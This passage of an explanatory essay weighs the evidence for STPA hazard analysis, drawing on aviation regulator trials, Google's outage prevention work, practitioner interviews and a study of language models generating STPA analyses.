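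The experiment is based on nine lists of requirements, three for each method, written by students with little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have also developed software for STPA. In the later comparison on an image generator, FMEA and STPA produced equally long lists. Neither study included HAZOP, so neither shows that STPA would do better than a good HAZOP team.

### Engine shutdowns that certification missed

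Aviation regulators ran a more realistic test. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. About 20 experts from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the United Nations' civil aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. Another team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, which the analysts saw only after finishing their analysis.

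One system was software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust so that the aircraft doesn't run off the runway. It acts when the aircraft is on the ground and the engine doesn't respond to the pilots' command for low thrust. The analysts identified flight as one situation in which a shutdown command would be unsafe. They then looked for ways the software could wrongly register that the aircraft was on the ground with a stuck engine.

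vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, list three design flaws that the analysts found, each of which could make software shut down both engines. One requires no part to fail. In certain conditions, it is enough for a pilot to move the thrust levers faster than usual.

The service records showed that software of this kind had shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016, causing only delays. In 2018, another such shutdown left an aircraft stuck on the runway after landing. The crew could not restart the engines, and maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched those the analysts had found.

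This is the strongest evidence that STPA finds hazards other methods miss, because these analysts found serious flaws without knowing about the incidents. The researchers who used STPA on a drug-misuse score may have already known the score's main flaw.

The test still has weaknesses. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he had an interest in the result. The people who chose the systems and led the workshops could also have steered the analysts towards the answers if they knew them. No second group repeated the standard analysis on the same systems, so part of the success may have come simply from having more experts look again. vanHoudt and Thomas also don't report how many in-service problems the analysts missed, or how many of their reported flaws turned out to be harmless.

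All of the experts said that STPA identifies scenarios that current methods can overlook, and 87% wanted it in safety assessments. When asked whether it would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% gave no answer. These percentages are consistent with a group of 16, in which 6% is one person. Investigators had already published the causes of the two 737 MAX crashes, so the experts were giving their opinions with hindsight.

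The industry's guidance is more cautious than Leveson. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) quotes a document that presents STPA as a "supplemental lens" to use alongside the established aviation methods. The evidence supports using STPA this way more than it supports replacing those methods. The engine flaws show that STPA can find problems the standard process missed, but nobody in the project tested whether the standard process finds any that STPA misses.

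### Google's outages

Google has used STPA to prevent outages. Mylius describes a pilot, reported in 2021, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They identified defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If each engineer spent half their time on it, the pilot took about five person-months, which is cheap for a company of Google's size if it prevents even one major outage. But the incidents had already happened, and the estimate is much weaker evidence if the engineers knew about them during the analysis.

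*The demon of the gaps*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, criticises asking how many past incidents a technique would have prevented. People who ask this assume that each fix would certainly have worked, although engineers know that reliability work only improves the odds. If each of four fixes independently had a 70% chance of stopping its incident, they would stop 2.8 incidents on average, and the chance of stopping all four would be only 24%.

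Google engineers later gave a worked example in an article published by USENIX, a computing association, in December 2024. Google limits how much computing power each internal service may use, and a program called the quota rightsizer lowers the limit for services that consistently use less. Lowering the limit below what a service needs is an unsafe control action. In 2021 the rightsizer received far too low a usage figure for a critical service and calculated a new limit from it. The system waited several weeks before applying the change so that someone could step in. But it didn't notify anyone the change was coming, and when the change took effect, there was a significant outage.

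The engineers had put a lot of work into the rightsizer's calculation and much less into checking the figures it received. They say that STPA often exposes this imbalance, because analysts have to examine the feedback as well as the commands. The same article reports that each analysis takes "engineer-weeks" and that Google has found and dealt with hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. It does not estimate how many would have caused one, or how many Google's usual reviews would have caught.

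### Would a second team get the same result?

The Stuttgart experiment doesn't show whether two teams would get the same results, because no two groups used the same method on the same system. If two teams draw different control structures, the rest of their analyses will differ too, because analysts can only examine the commands that appear in their diagram.

Older methods also give inconsistent results. Leveson cites two evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment, from the 1980s and 2002, in which results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. One team might calculate an accident every hundred years and another, one every hundred thousand years. This is a good reason not to trust a single calculated probability, but it isn't evidence that two STPA teams would agree.

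The result also depends on who leads the team. Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator, usually someone who has led large projects for years, and that success is limited without one. Even talented engineers can struggle with the method. MIT's *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project in which highly educated and experienced engineers spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing the expected results. An auditor had to help decide whether to continue, change direction or pause.

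If supporters blame every disappointing project on poor execution, no result can count against the method. Judging execution against a published standard can avoid this problem. The auditor compared the project with SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that sets out the steps of an STPA and what each must produce. In a fair trial, someone would check each analysis against the standard before anyone knew which hazards had turned out to be real.

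Supporters also reply that STPA makes an analyst's judgements open to audit, but reviewers can dispute a judgement in the analysis more easily than they can notice an omission. Having two teams work separately would help with omissions. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in the bank's system and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it also found half of all the hazards, there are about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so both have missed about ten. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of hazard, as two teams of programmers might. Using two teams also roughly doubles the cost, but a company could try it on one important system to learn how far to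 trust a single team.

### Does it prevent harm?

Leveson describes an American defence programme that used STPA before the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The analysts had found weaknesses that the attackers later exploited, and the programme was protected. But this is one programme, and many organisations escaped the attack without using STPA. She also reports that a large defence contractor claims a return of 15–20% on what it spends on the method. To calculate that, the contractor would have had to estimate the cost of problems that never happened.

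Better evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a company averages four major outages a year and hopes that STPA will halve the number. Even if the analysis achieved nothing, the company would have a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer outages in a given year, assuming that outages occur independently. Over five years it would expect 20 outages, and the chance of seeing ten or fewer would fall to about 1%. But in five years the company will also have replaced much of its software, so it couldn't be sure that STPA caused the improvement. For accidents as rare as plane crashes or AI catastrophes, collecting enough data would take too long.

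Comparing whole industries doesn't solve this. Rismani and colleagues note that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, but that new regulations and changes inside companies came with it. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of the analysis from the effects of those other changes.

Companies also have little reason to publish what they find. The experts in the FAA project observed that a manufacturer that shows a regulator new weaknesses it found with a new method could face delayed certification and more scrutiny. An AI developer that finds a gap in its own safeguards has a similar reason to keep quiet.

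A company with hundreds of similar services could test STPA by analyzing a random half of them this year, leaving the rest until next year, and comparing the number of outages in the two groups. Google seems well placed to do this. The trial would not show whether STPA prevents rare catastrophes, but it would give much better evidence than estimates of what the method would have prevented.

### What practitioners thought of it

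Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre, and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes and was followed by ten minutes of discussion.

The practitioners liked both methods for bringing order to work they described as improvised. FMEA's steps reminded some of them of exercises they already did, which would make the method easier to introduce. But they criticised it for leaving out how people use a system. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, and that it shows several places where someone could intervene. An ethicist warned that any such diagram simplifies social life and uses poor stand-ins for it. Others doubted that either method would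 work for a language model with no defined use.

Most of the obstacles came from how companies were run rather than from the methods. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers, so a risk assessment could look like a delay. Some people who assessed a system had no power to change it. A product manager said that the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. The practitioners wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it, but few companies will produce that evidence until they have tried the method.

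The participants had no expertise in safety engineering and were giving first impressions, and the interviews left too little time for them to comment properly on loss scenarios, the last step of STPA. Most worked in North America for large multinationals. Only two of the 30 were engineers, although engineers would have to build whatever the analysis required. People who already work on ethical risks may also be more sympathetic to a new risk method than their colleagues.

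An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, which Rismani and colleagues summarise, was more negative. Based on interviews with eight people, it found that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems. The obstacles included a lack of incentives for teams, the speed of the industry and a tendency to underestimate the work needed to make a system robust. Martelaro and colleagues still thought practitioners needed some framework of this kind. Neither set of interviews can show how well a team could use STPA over several months.

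Google's later experience, described in Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, fills part of that gap. The company began with a class of 40 in 2021. Engineers found the story of the Mars Polar Lander interesting but could not see how it applied to software, so the instructors switched to Google's own systems. A two-day course on drawing control structures was too short because participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. A later three-day workshop on the whole method filled up within days of its announcement, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems.

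Holthaus responded with short tutorials and a recorded course in which engineers start analysing their own system as they learn. He reports that a typical control structure at Google has only 10 to 15 boxes. In one case, a four-box diagram was enough to reveal that a controller lacked information it needed.

Google remains interested in the method. One of its engineers was due to teach it at USENIX's *STPA for Software Workshop* in March 2026, and Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* discusses adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. If companies use a shortened version, the evidence from aviation may not apply to it.

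Google also builds frontier models, but these accounts are about keeping its services running. They don't show that its AI researchers use STPA to decide whether a model is safe.

### Letting a language model do the analysis

Hong and colleagues propose using language models to overcome the shortage of time and experts. In their analysis of a hiking assistant, GPT-4o listed hazards, proposed 10 to 15 controls for each, and looked for ways the new controls could go wrong. The researchers hope such analysis will become routine even for everyday software, which would otherwise get none.

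Generating a hazard takes far less work than judging it. If an engineer spent five minutes on each of the 1,159 hazards in that analysis, the review would take about 97 hours, or more than two working weeks. Having the model merge similar hazards first, as the researchers did, saves most of that time but could also hide an important hazard inside a vague one. Their paper gives only one example and doesn't compare the results with those of a team working without a model, so it shows that the process is possible but not how much effort it saves or what it misses.

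*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, reports more measurements. Its tool prompts a language model to list the losses, hazards, controllers and control actions. Ordinary software then creates four entries for every control action, one for each way it could be unsafe, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The researchers gave four models the same instructions and the same description of the tool itself.

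| Model | Entries for unsafe control actions | Control actions this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 62 |

Since every control action gets exactly four entries, the models must have identified different control actions. The software guarantees that all four types are covered for each action, but it can't add a controller that the model left out. If a model left the managers out of the bank's control structure, the tool could produce a full table that omits the number of analysts. A longer list isn't necessarily better, because a model can split one command into several.

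Results varied less between runs of the same model. Gemini produced 128 entries in all three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253, typically varying by about 17. The content can still change when the count is steady. In a separate test with two weaker models and five sets of instructions, the most detailed instructions produced the steadiest number of entries but the least agreement between runs about which safety principles appeared in the analysis.

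Even measuring agreement is difficult. An early version of the tool compared items by their labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controllers. Matching items by shared words worked better, but still found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than a method that compares meaning. Anyone comparing two human teams would also have to decide when differently worded hazards are the same.

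The researchers also tested whether written rules improve the tool's behaviour. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out a type of unsafe control action, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 with no rules, 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 specific rules for safety analysis. This suggests that a company should write detailed instructions for such a tool. But the scores only measure whether an answer avoids known faults, so an analysis that scores well could still miss important hazards.

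The researchers had derived eight principles for governing such tools, including keeping a log of every call to the model. They included all eight in the instructions for two stronger models, and all eight appeared in the models' analyses of the tool. The researchers took this as evidence that a model can derive the principles from the tool's design, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the models could have repeated their instructions. In a separate test, the weaker models produced an average of about five principles when their instructions contained none, and only three when they contained all eight. An earlier run had suggested that stronger instructions bring out more of the principles, but the researchers report that this result disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

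When one model's answers were cut off in eight places, the tool logged the failure and marked those entries "not applicable" in the table. An engineer who read only the table might wrongly conclude that the model had considered those eight cases and found no danger.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much more capable. The stronger models in the study also produced fuller analyses, so newer ones will probably miss less. All the experiments together cost tens of dollars, so a company could easily run several models and compare their control structures before going further. However, models trained on similar data may all overlook the same controller. The study also did not compare the models with human experts analysing the same systems. A fair test would give descriptions of systems with known flaws, such as the engine software, to a language model, a team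 of engineers, and a team using the model, provided that the flaws were not in the model's training data.
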